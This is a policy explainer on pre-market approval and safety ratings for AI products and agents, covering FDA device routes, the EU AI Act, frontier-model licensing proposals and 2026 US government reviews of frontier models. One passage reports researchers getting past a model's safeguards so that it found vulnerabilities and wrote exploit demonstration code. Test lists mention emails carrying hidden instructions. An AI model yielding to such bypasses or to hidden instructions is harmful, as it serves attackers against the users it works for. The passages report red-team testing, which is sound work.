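# Approval before sale and safety-and-foreseeability ratings for AI products

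## What approval before sale and safety ratings are

Under pre-market approval, nobody may sell a product until an authority has examined evidence about it and allowed the sale. The best-known example is medicine. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. A safety rating is a published score for how likely and how severe a product's harms are under stated conditions of use, like the stars that crash-test programmes award to cars. A rating can also cover foreseeability, meaning how well people can predict what will go wrong. Lawyers, legislators and heads of AI companies have proposed versions of these tools for artificial intelligence. Both are hardest to apply to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out actions with tools, such as sending messages or making payments, with limited human direction.

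Under approval regulation, a government authority decides whether a product may be sold, and its refusal is legally binding. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a minimum of experiments on the product combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on those experiments. Without the power to refuse a licence, the authority could only require testing, and it would have only paperwork to judge if no experiments were required.

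A rating alone doesn't keep a product off the market. It works by influencing the people who read it, such as a customer choosing between two vendors or an insurer setting a premium. A law could also combine ratings with approval before sale by requiring a minimum score before a product can be sold.

### Four neighbouring tools

Four other arrangements sit close to these, and public debate often mixes up their names.

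| Tool | Who must act | When | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-market approval | The maker applies and the authority decides | Before sale | The maker; if the evidence is unclear, no sale |
| Safety rating | The rater tests and publishes; the maker may have to give access | Before or after sale | The rater, who has to defend the grade |
| Notification | The maker informs the authority | Usually before or at launch | The authority, which needs grounds to step in |
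| Licensing of firms | The firm applies for permission to do a kind of work | Before the work starts, then at renewal | The firm, for its competence and procedures |
| Certification | The maker applies to an authorised body, often by choice | Usually before sale | The maker, but only if it wants the certificate |
| Liability after harm | The injured person brings a claim | After the harm | Usually the injured person |

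Most of the practical difference lies in the last column. If nobody yet knows whether a new product is safe, approval keeps it off the market until the maker has produced the evidence, which also delays products that turn out to be safe. Under notification, the product goes on sale unless the authority finds a reason to object. Under liability, it also goes on sale, and the question of safety comes up only when someone is hurt and sues. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, sees promise in an FDA-style regime for AI because companies would have to vet their systems before release.

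According to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a person who sues for negligence generally has to show both that the defendant took too little care and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, which usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities, the injured person doesn't have to show a lack of care.

"Licence" is the most ambiguous word in the list, because a licence can cover a firm or a product. A bank's licence covers the firm, while a drug's approval covers the drug. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) note in a footnote to *Frontier AI Regulation* that a government could license either the activity or the entity. For software, licensing the firm is convenient because the licence remains valid each time a product is updated, but a well-run firm can still ship a bad product.

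European product law has a variant called conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks before sale that a product meets legal requirements. The check is compulsory, like approval, but many products do not need an authority's permission.

### Model, product and deployment

An agent's mistake may itself be a harmful action, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) distinguishes "copilots", which produce content on request, from "autopilots", which pursue a goal on the user's behalf. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It could order groceries or book a flight by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

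Consider an imaginary clinic that buys an agent for its front office. The agent reads the clinic's email, books patients into the calendar and pays suppliers' invoices. At least three organisations have a hand in what it does:

- A developer trained the model, the large neural network that reads the text and chooses the next step.
- A vendor built the product. It wrote the standing instructions, such as a rule about invoices from unknown suppliers, and the connecting software (engineers call it scaffolding) that links the model to email, calendar and bank.
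- The clinic runs the deployment, which is the product at work in one place with one set of permissions. It decides which inbox the agent may read, and above what sum a receptionist has to confirm a payment.

Suppose a fraudster emails an invoice that looks like the cleaning company's but has a different account number. The model might notice something odd, or the product might compare the number with earlier invoices. If both fail, the loss depends on the clinic's own limit on unconfirmed payments. With a $200 limit the loss is an annoyance, but with no limit it could be most of the month's money. The model is the same in both cases, so an authority that had examined only the model would have known little about the harm.

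The problem predates current agents. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, an early agent. By Marcus's account, within weeks of OpenAI releasing plugins for ChatGPT, developers outside the company had built this open-source software, which let such systems access source code and the internet. Interface calls the legal side of this the "many hands" problem. When separate parties gather the data, train and fine-tune the model, write the scaffolding and design the interface, an injured person may be unable to show whose conduct caused the harm. Agents that delegate work to other agents increase the number of parties involved.

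Drugs and cars are simpler to approve than AI agents. A tablet's composition is fixed when it leaves the factory. A car has one main job, and although newer cars take software updates, the body and brakes stay the same. In the clinic's case, the vendor can rewrite the agent's instructions, the developer can replace the model, and the clinic can add permissions, all at any time. An approval granted in January is therefore weak evidence about the combination of instructions, model and permissions in use in March.

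Even a frozen version does not always behave the same way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. The team also used only one scaffold for each set of tasks and warned that a different one could produce a quite different reliability profile. A score therefore applies, strictly, only to the combination of model and scaffold that the testers ran.

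Carpenter and Ezell list reasons why approval, "simplistically applied", fits the most capable AI models badly. The regulated product is hard to define, many actors share the work, and the risks can spread from one place to another. Some of the harms also involve Knightian uncertainty, meaning nobody can put a sensible probability on them.

A regulator can still approve a product by narrowing what it approves, as drug regulators do when they approve a medicine for one condition. In the clinic's case, the regulator could approve a named version of the agent for bookings and for payments below a fixed sum. The hard part is then noticing when the vendor or the clinic has broken those terms.

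### Safety and foreseeability

How much harm a product does is separate from how well anyone can predict that harm. Imagine two versions of the clinic's agent. Version A books the wrong slot once in every 50 tasks, always when a patient asks in a single email to move two appointments, and each mistake costs about $5 of a receptionist's time. Version B makes one mistake in every 10,000 tasks, costing $1,000 on average, but nobody can predict what it will be. The agent may pay an invoice twice or send a patient's test results to the wrong person. Over 10,000 tasks, A makes 200 mistakes and B makes one, so each version costs about $1,000.

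The two versions have the same expected cost. But the clinic can prevent almost all of A's mistakes by sending every two-appointment email to a person, whereas it doesn't know which emails a person should check to catch B's.

Rabanser and colleagues favor version A because they hold that failing in expected ways is better than failing rarely but unpredictably. That seems too strong as a general rule. An agent that predictably leaked every patient's file would be worse than version B, and a forecast is useful only if somebody can act on it. But predictability still matters, so a single number for "safety" would leave out something buyers need.

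There is some evidence that safety and predictability do not always improve together in real systems. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first set was 26 airline customer-service requests involving refunds, changed bookings and cancellations, which are fairly similar to the clinic's work. On these, the newest models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones. Most breaches were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were wrong charges or refunds. Newer models were also generally better at telling their own successes from their failures. On the second set, 165 general-assistant tasks involving web browsing and file handling, the ability to tell successes from failures did not noticeably improve, and it got worse in some of the most recent models. Newer models are therefore not automatically more predictable,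 though two small test sets are weak evidence for any broader conclusion.

A later survey, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), also separates predictability from safety. It adds that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. Version B has this pattern, which is hard to see in an average.

"Foreseeable" has a legal meaning and a measurable one. In law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. Measured predictability is how closely advance forecasts of a system's behaviour match what it then does. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, for whether the agent's own stated confidence matches its results. An agent that flagged its doubtful bookings would score well on their measure even if no outsider could have guessed which bookings those would be. A vendor with a poor forecasting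 record could still lose in court, because the legal test concerns the kind of harm, and misdirected payments are an obvious kind of harm from software that pays bills.

### Where the idea came from

Proposals to examine software agents before release are about thirty years old. *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (Karnow, 1996) suggested a "Turing Registry" that would inspect and certify agents and compensate victims without requiring proof of fault. It would charge each developer a premium that rose with the agent's autonomy, which was in effect a safety rating. In the paper's example, airlines and hotels would admit only travel-booking agents that carried the registry's encrypted certificate.

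Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed a public agency to certify AI systems. Applicants would submit their complete source code and test results. Scherer chose not to give the agency the FDA's power to ban products, so uncertified systems could still go on sale, but under harsher liability.

Full approval before sale came with Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), which proposed barring the sale of certain complex and dangerous algorithms until a federal agency had found them safe and effective for their intended use. Tutt also sketched a five-step scale for deciding which algorithms deserved scrutiny, from "white box" programs that follow fixed instructions, through "black box" ones whose behaviour is difficult or impossible to predict or explain, up to systems that improve themselves. The scale resembles a foreseeability rating, but it would not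 sort today's products very well, since almost any agent built on a large language model would rank as "black box" or higher.

At a US congressional hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He intended the scheme for future systems much more powerful than the products then available, and it included independent audits and tests that a model must pass before deployment. Marcus wanted developers to show that a system's benefits outweighed its harms and to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a new agency was necessary.

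Two months later Anderljung and colleagues proposed a more detailed version for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They would require a licence to deploy such a model widely. They might also require one to develop it, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use their models internally. They too thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

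In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a framework for AI legislation. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that its first item was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The law firm Akin Gump summarised the same item as a duty to register. Licensing would be a much stricter requirement if it called for proof and registration called only for a form.

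These schemes also differ in what they would examine. Karnow's registry would have inspected the clinic's agent. Altman's threshold would apply to the developer of the underlying model, if the model was capable enough, but not to the vendor. According to Akin Gump, the senators' framework covered both sophisticated models and models "used in high-risk situations". It might therefore have covered the clinic's agent, which was used in a medical setting. When the US government began reviewing AI before release in 2026, it also started with frontier models.

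## How an approval process works, from application to changes after sale

Most proposals to approve AI products before sale borrow their procedure from the FDA. An authority that copied it would have to decide which products need review, what their makers must submit, who runs the tests, how good the results must be, and how to handle products that change after approval. The FDA already reviews medical software, and in December 2025 it cleared an app that uses a language model to talk to patients.

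### The drug model

A drug company tests a new molecule on animals and then on people. Before the human trials begin, the company needs the FDA's permission to study the molecule as an "investigational new drug". In Carpenter and Ezell's account, Phase I trials then check for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phases II and III examine safety and benefit in patients. The FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company. The company then submits a massive dossier of trial results and manufacturing data, along with the proposed label, and the FDA decides from the dossier whether to allow the sale.

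The company does the testing and the FDA judges it. The FDA can dictate how the company runs its trials because the company needs the results to get approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would want for itself, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. Most of the system's cost comes from those tests rather than from the agency's decision. A drug company also has good reason to maintain a good relationship with the FDA, since its profits depend on drugs it will submit later. That incentive would be weaker for a start-up with a single AI agent to sell.

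Approval normally comes with conditions. The FDA approves a drug for named uses, reviews the warnings on the label, and often orders further trials once the drug is on sale. It also collects reports of side effects. If the drug turns out worse than the trials suggested, the agency can change the label or take the drug off the market.

### Device classes and routes to market

The FDA's device rules are a closer model for AI because they cover software and sort products by risk. Class I is for low-risk devices such as bandages, Class II is for moderate-risk devices such as powered wheelchairs, and Class III is for high-risk devices such as pacemakers. A device's class largely determines its route to market.

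| Route | Usual class | What the maker has to show before sale | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | I | Nothing, though rules on manufacturing, labelling and reports of harm still apply | None |
| 510(k) clearance | II | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate | A comparison with the predicate and laboratory or software tests, sometimes clinical data |
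| De Novo | I or II, with no predicate | Reasonable assurance that the new type of device is safe and effective under the rules for its class | Tests, often with clinical data |
| Premarket approval | III | Reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective | Usually clinical trials |

The name 510(k) comes from a section of the US statute on food, drugs and cosmetics. Strictly speaking, the FDA "clears" a device on this route and "approves" one only after full premarket approval, which works much like drug approval. To get clearance, the maker has to show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. If the FDA finds that the two devices are not equivalent, the maker can still try one of the harder routes.

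Whether this process applies depends on the product's intended use. The clinic's agent from the previous section books patients into a calendar and pays suppliers. US law does not count software for a health care facility's administrative work, including appointment schedules and billing, as a medical device, so the agent needs no FDA review, even if it could lose a lot of money.

Suppose the vendor adds a feature so that when a patient writes in about chest pain, the agent tells them whether to go to an emergency department or wait for an appointment. This function has a medical purpose and is probably a device, so the vendor has to find a predicate or apply through De Novo. The payments stay outside the review even though the same model handles them. A law that covered AI agents in general would need a different trigger, such as the power to spend money without a person's confirmation.

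### What the FDA examined in an AI device

By 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The great majority went through the 510(k) process. One of them, UpDoc, is similar enough to the clinic's agent to be worth following in detail.

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. The patient reports blood glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app tells the patient how much insulin to take. A doctor sets the plan beforehand, including the type of insulin, the maximum dose and the rule for adjusting the dose. Steptoe reports that a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The company calls UpDoc the first FDA-cleared medical software with a language model that patients talk to directly.

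The FDA's (2025) clearance letter for UpDoc comes with the company's summary of its application. The predicate was d-Nav, an older app that also calculates the next insulin dose but takes its readings from a keypad or a linked glucose meter. The company tested UpDoc's software, its cybersecurity and whether people could use it properly, but did no clinical testing. The FDA received the application on September 29, 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, on December 23. It classified UpDoc, like d-Nav, under a regulation titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which refers to lung tests. Classification by similarity can therefore place a product under a regulation whose title describes a very different use.

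For the dose calculation, the comparison with d-Nav seems reasonable, since both apps work from glucose readings and a doctor's plan, but UpDoc's conversation with the patient is new. If the patient says "118" and the language model records "180", the algorithm will correctly calculate a dose for the wrong reading. To limit the damage, UpDoc by default caps each dose change at 20 percent. It also locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover. The public summary gives no error rate for the conversation, so an outsider can't tell how often these safeguards would be needed.

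The vendor of the clinic's agent could copy this design. The model would ask the patient about the chest pain, and a fixed checklist written by doctors would determine the advice. If the model chose the advice instead, the agent would be much harder to match with a predicate. So the 510(k) route favors narrow designs, which is probably good for safety. It is much less useful for agents bought for their ability to make decisions on their own.

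### When the product changes

A maker must submit a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to a device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker first decides for itself whether a change requires a submission, and must document that decision. If it wrongly decides that no submission is necessary, it is selling the device illegally.

This would mean a lot of paperwork for software that changes every few weeks. The FDA therefore lets the maker include a predetermined change control plan in the original application, which describes future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has cleared the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), dates the first such plans to 2020, several years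 before Congress authorised them.

UpDoc's plan has five categories:

- revised default settings and clinical definitions that leave the decision logic alone
- additional insulin products
- more dosing options within the cleared logic
- improvements to the interface that do not alter safety-critical steps
- new ways to enter the same data

None of the five mentions a change of language model. To replace its model, UpDoc would have to work out whether the replacement needed a new submission.

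If the FDA cleared the chest-pain feature in January and the developer released a better, cheaper model in March, the clinic's vendor would face the same question. A new application that took as long as UpDoc's would keep the clinic on the old model until June. If the developer released a new model every three months, the FDA would clear each one at about the time the next came out.

The vendor could instead write model changes into its plan. It might keep a set of 2,000 patient emails, 200 of them describing emergencies, and promise to install a new model only if it misses no more emergencies than the old one. This would be quick, and the FDA could check the test set in advance. But a new model may fail on emails unlike any of the 2,000. It may also respond differently to parts of the product that the plan doesn't cover, such as the instruction to ignore commands hidden in an email.

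Sometimes a product changes without the vendor choosing it, because a developer that serves its model over the internet can alter the model while the vendor's code stays the same. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recounts a proposal that the firm, a consultancy for makers of medical software, put to the FDA in 2024. The maker would rerun its performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. This would detect a large drop in performance by the next morning, but the altered model would already have been answering patients for up to a day.

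### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices that use AI models that produce text, images or other content. The agency asked for comments on 26 questions by October 19. On its page for the paper, the FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and leaves open whether existing law would permit the approaches discussed.

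The paper sorts functions along two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four steps on this axis: giving information, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second axis ranks the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. According to Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department ranks high. Autonomous software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomous software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

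The clinic's chest-pain feature would therefore be near the severe end, even though it only sends emails. The vendor couldn't move the feature lower by adding "talk to your doctor", because the FDA would look at what the emails actually push the patient to do.

Lenz compares the two axes to the standard method for medical devices, which calculates risk by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. The comparison is loose because independence affects whether a person catches an error before it reaches the patient, but doesn't determine how often the software makes one. A very reliable autonomous function could be safer than an unreliable one whose supervisor has stopped paying attention. The FDA can use the grid to decide how much evidence to ask for, and that evidence then has to show how often the device goes wrong.

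For that evidence, the FDA borrows from the way medicine examines doctors. Nobody tests a doctor on every case they might meet, and nobody can test a chatbot on every possible message. The maker would start with benchmarks, large sets of test cases run outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements that these might cover. Several bear directly on the clinic's agent:

- Does it recognise an emergency, without sending everyone to hospital?
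- Does it stay within its task when an email contains hidden instructions or emotional pressure?
- Does it give the same answer when a patient rephrases the question?
- Does it notice when a tool has failed, and stop for a human check before an irreversible action?

Clinical confirmation would follow, with methods that range from old patient records to a prospective trial. "Shadow deployment" falls between these and would suit the clinic well. For a month, the agent would draft an answer to every email about symptoms, but patients would get only the nurse's reply. Reviewers could then compare the two. The FDA would want the reviewers, including any that are language models, to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer.

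The FDA's most consequential question in the paper is whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. Innolitics is strongly in favour, arguing that a study before sale tests one version of the model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. The firm sells its services to such companies, but its point about versions is a good one, given how quickly the clinic's January approval went out of date. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices and has been reluctant to go through with it.

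Whether the exchange makes sense depends on what the monitoring would find. If it finds 50 double bookings in the first month, the patients have lost some time and the vendor can fix the fault. But if a patient had a heart attack after the agent told them to wait, finding the fault afterward is too late to help that patient. One answer, based on the second axis of the FDA's grid, is to allow the exchange only where a wrong output has limited consequences.

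### The comments on the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of the more detailed is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the two axes but says they give makers and reviewers no consistent way to place a device. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also worries that a small difference in how someone describes a device could lead to a very different burden, which would push companies to design around the boundaries instead of the risks.

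Those two requests conflict, because clear criteria create boundaries. The FDA could reduce the problem by varying the number of test cases or the frequency of monitoring gradually across the grid. It couldn't vary every requirement this way, because a maker either has to run a prospective trial or doesn't.

The Chamber also wants the grid to stay separate from the legal classes and to guide only risk management and the amount of evidence required. Covington pointed out that the FDA hadn't explained how the grid maps onto Classes I to III, or how closely it would review products in each region of the grid. Until it does, the vendor of the clinic's agent could place the chest-pain feature on the grid and still not know which application to file.

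Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This argument is persuasive for the model and the product, but less so for the settings that the clinic controls, such as whether a nurse reads the agent's replies before they go out.

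Binding rules may take years. According to Covington, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has since made AI a guidance priority for fiscal year 2027, so parts of the framework could come sooner.

### A pilot that puts patients before approval

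The FDA is already trying out an approach that replaces evidence before sale with evidence after it. Its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* began taking expressions of interest in January 2026. The pilot accompanies a new payment model in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, and covers conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. A company can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements while the company supplies its device under the payment model. These may include authorisation before sale and the rules on informed consent and ethics review that normally govern experiments on patients.

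The FDA plans to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. A device must not have the potential for serious risk to patients. The FDA looks for data showing that the device is adequately safe, along with a monitoring plan, performance goals and a date for a proper application. Companies would then report regularly on harm and progress, for instance every six months. A manufacturer ordinarily gathers evidence and applies before it sells, but under this plan it would supply patients first and use what happens to them as part of its evidence.

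The FDA's pilot had four participants after the agency added Limbic and SonderMind to Dexcom and Cadence, according to MedTech Dive. Limbic's product is the most like an AI agent. It phones people with anxiety or depression and gives them cognitive behavioural therapy in sessions that last 20 minutes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. A clinician oversees the service, and Limbic excludes patients with any of several conditions. The risk stays low largely because of these exclusions, which depend on somebody screening each patient correctly.

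The pilot's legal basis is open to doubt. The FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) questions whether the statute lets the agency leave some devices on the market without authorisation while requiring it for similar devices outside the programme. The pilot also won't help the clinic, because its booking agent isn't a medical device and the agent's chest-pain feature could do serious harm.

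### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers many more sectors than the FDA does, but in most of them no authority has to approve a product before it is sold. The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and emergency patient triage. Before selling a system for one of these uses, its provider (the Act's word for the maker) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider also writes technical documentation, signs a declaration that the system complies, and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on toys and kettles.

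For nearly all the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The main exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition. There the provider needs an assessment by an outside organisation, known as a notified body, unless it has fully applied the official European standards or common specifications. If AI is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check under other EU laws, such as a lift, the notified body examines the AI as part of that check.

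Under self-assessment, the maker still has to write up the evidence, but no outside body judges it before sale. An authority can demand the documents later and order an unsafe system off the market. In this respect, the EU scheme is closer to the FDA's treatment of exempt devices than to drug approval, though it requires much more paperwork than the FDA does for those devices.

The duties do not apply yet, so nobody can say how well the assessments work. They were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, as The National Law Review reported that month.

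AI agents will fit the Act poorly, because it classifies a system mainly by the purpose its provider intended. The clinic's agent does nothing on the high-risk list when it books appointments and pays invoices. But recruitment is on the list, and someone at the clinic might tell the agent to pick the best five of 80 applicants for a receptionist job. If the vendor never intended the agent for that use, the clinic has changed its purpose and may take on the provider's duties. That one instruction could mean the clinic has to carry out a conformity assessment for a model it didn't build and can't inspect.

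A vendor could forbid recruitment in its terms or block such requests in the software. Blocking would protect better, but a general office agent has hundreds of uses, and the vendor would have to recognise each one that matters. Whether the law should expect the vendor to anticipate such a use is a separate question about foreseeable misuse.

The Act's rule on updates resembles the FDA's. A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which broadly means a change that it didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider described in advance do not count. A vendor that assesses itself would need to do some testing and prepare new documents to replace the model, but it wouldn't have to wait for an official decision. That makes updates faster than under a 510(k), but it also lets the vendor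 decide whether its own new version is good enough.

### Approval designs for frontier models

Under most proposals for frontier AI, an authority would decide whether a model can be released, much as the FDA decides on the products it reviews. *Safe before Sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, uses the FDA's oversight of medical devices as a template for regulating foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Developers would have to prove safety to a regulator before release. Independent evaluators would get access to the model and its documentation, and industry fees would help fund the regulator. Scrutiny would continue throughout the model's life.

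Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring approval only for the largest AI projects, first before a large training run and again before deployment. The device rules have no close equivalent to the first approval. Like the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues considered, it would guard against harm before release. But there is no model to test at that stage, so the regulator would have to judge the developer's plans and security. Salvador also identifies problems that a regulator would have to solve, including companies that deploy without permission and the lack of settled criteria for when a model is ready.

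Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval fits frontier AI well, and they set out the conditions that let it work for drugs. The table applies five of these conditions to the clinic's agent.

| Condition | Drugs | The clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| The product is identifiable | A molecule, which the law defines | A model, instructions, tools and permissions, each of which can change |
| The firms are identifiable | High costs and patents make them visible | A few developers of frontier models, but a great many vendors |
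| The risks are measurable | Known harms, such as liver damage, with established statistics | Wrong payments are easy to count, but novel failures are not |
| The regulator can observe testing | Companies register trials, and hospitals and outside experts take part | A vendor can test in private and submit its best results |
| Secret development is difficult | Prescribers and insurers notice an unlisted product | Anyone with an open-weight model can build an agent |

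A law could improve some of these, for example by requiring vendors to register tests before running them. Carpenter and Ezell make the same point about drugs, where the law helped to create the product category and the visible trials. They also suspect that approval works better in an industry with few firms. That favours applying it to the few companies that train frontier models, and may explain why so many designs do so.

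Regulating model developers makes approval manageable, but the approval then covers models rather than the products built on them. Suppose 500 vendors build office agents on one model. If the regulator approves the model, the developer applies once, but nobody examines whether a clinic's agent checks account numbers. The regulator could examine that check by approving each product instead, but a new version of the model could then bring in 500 applications at about the same time.

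In its August paper on medical devices, the FDA says that the maker must evaluate the finished device as configured for real use, even when another company supplied the model. To reduce repeated work, the FDA suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the model's developer would confidentially give the agency information about training data, known failures and how it announces updates. A device maker could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but would still have to prove that its own device is safe. Innolitics reports that the FDA sees little incentive for developers to disclose so much. A device maker with a large contract might be able to insist, but a small one probably couldn't.

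A regulator could combine the two levels. In March, the developer of the clinic's model would get the new version approved and update its master file. The vendor would run its 2,000 patient emails and a set of fake invoices through the new combination, and would apply again only if the results fell outside its plan. The clinic's own settings, such as its limit on unconfirmed payments, would still go unreviewed unless the vendor's approval had set a maximum that the clinic couldn't change.

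## Government review of frontier models in the United States in 2026

No federal law in 2026 required a company to get a frontier model approved before release. In June, however, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and got OpenAI to hold back a third. Government researchers tested the models before officials eased the restrictions, so the result closely resembled approval before sale.

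### The June order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Its section on frontier models deals with a single danger, which is that people could use them to break into computer systems. Under the text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to produce two things:

- a classified set of tests for a model's hacking ability, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates it a "covered frontier model"
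- a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access, and choose with officials the "trusted partners" who get the model first

The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Much of the press, including ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), described this as 30 days before public release, which can come much later. If a developer gave a model to its partners on September 1 and released it to the public on October 1, the government could have it from August 2, about 60 days before the public.

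Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for new AI models. Under section 5(c), it gives nobody a right they could enforce in court. A developer could therefore skip the review without breaking any rule, and those that took part could not legally compel an answer by a given date.

The order also sets no standard that a model must meet to pass. The NSA's threshold determines only which models the government examines, and a model that is very good at hacking can still be safe to release with the right safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval requires both experiments and a power to refuse, and the order provides only for experiments.

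The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, because the criteria are classified. The public also cannot comment on the criteria, as it usually can on a federal standard. The firm warned that companies might come to treat the voluntary framework as an obligation.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on June 9. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of organisations to use in defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the US government and others in the weeks before the launch to look for ways around Fable's safeguards.

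On June 12, Anthropic received a letter that barred it from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for such access and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

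If the vendor of the clinic's agent had moved to Fable 5 on June 10, the agent would have stopped working two days later, on a Friday evening, even though nothing it does involves hacking. The vendor could have gone back to one of Anthropic's older models, which remained available, but it would have had to switch without warning and probably without much testing.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that when it gave the same problems to other models, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5.

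Anthropic had an interest in that result. But ABC News reported that Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those other public models already presented. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's complaint was that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

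On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of named organisations, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the controls on Mythos and Fable on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

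Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it's hard to see why the old safeguards justified a ban. The government might have had other evidence, but it told Anthropic very little and the public even less. Based on what is public, this looks like a wrongful refusal, because customers lost a product for almost three weeks over something people could already do with competing products.

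### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one headed by the National Cyber Director and one that advises the president on science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

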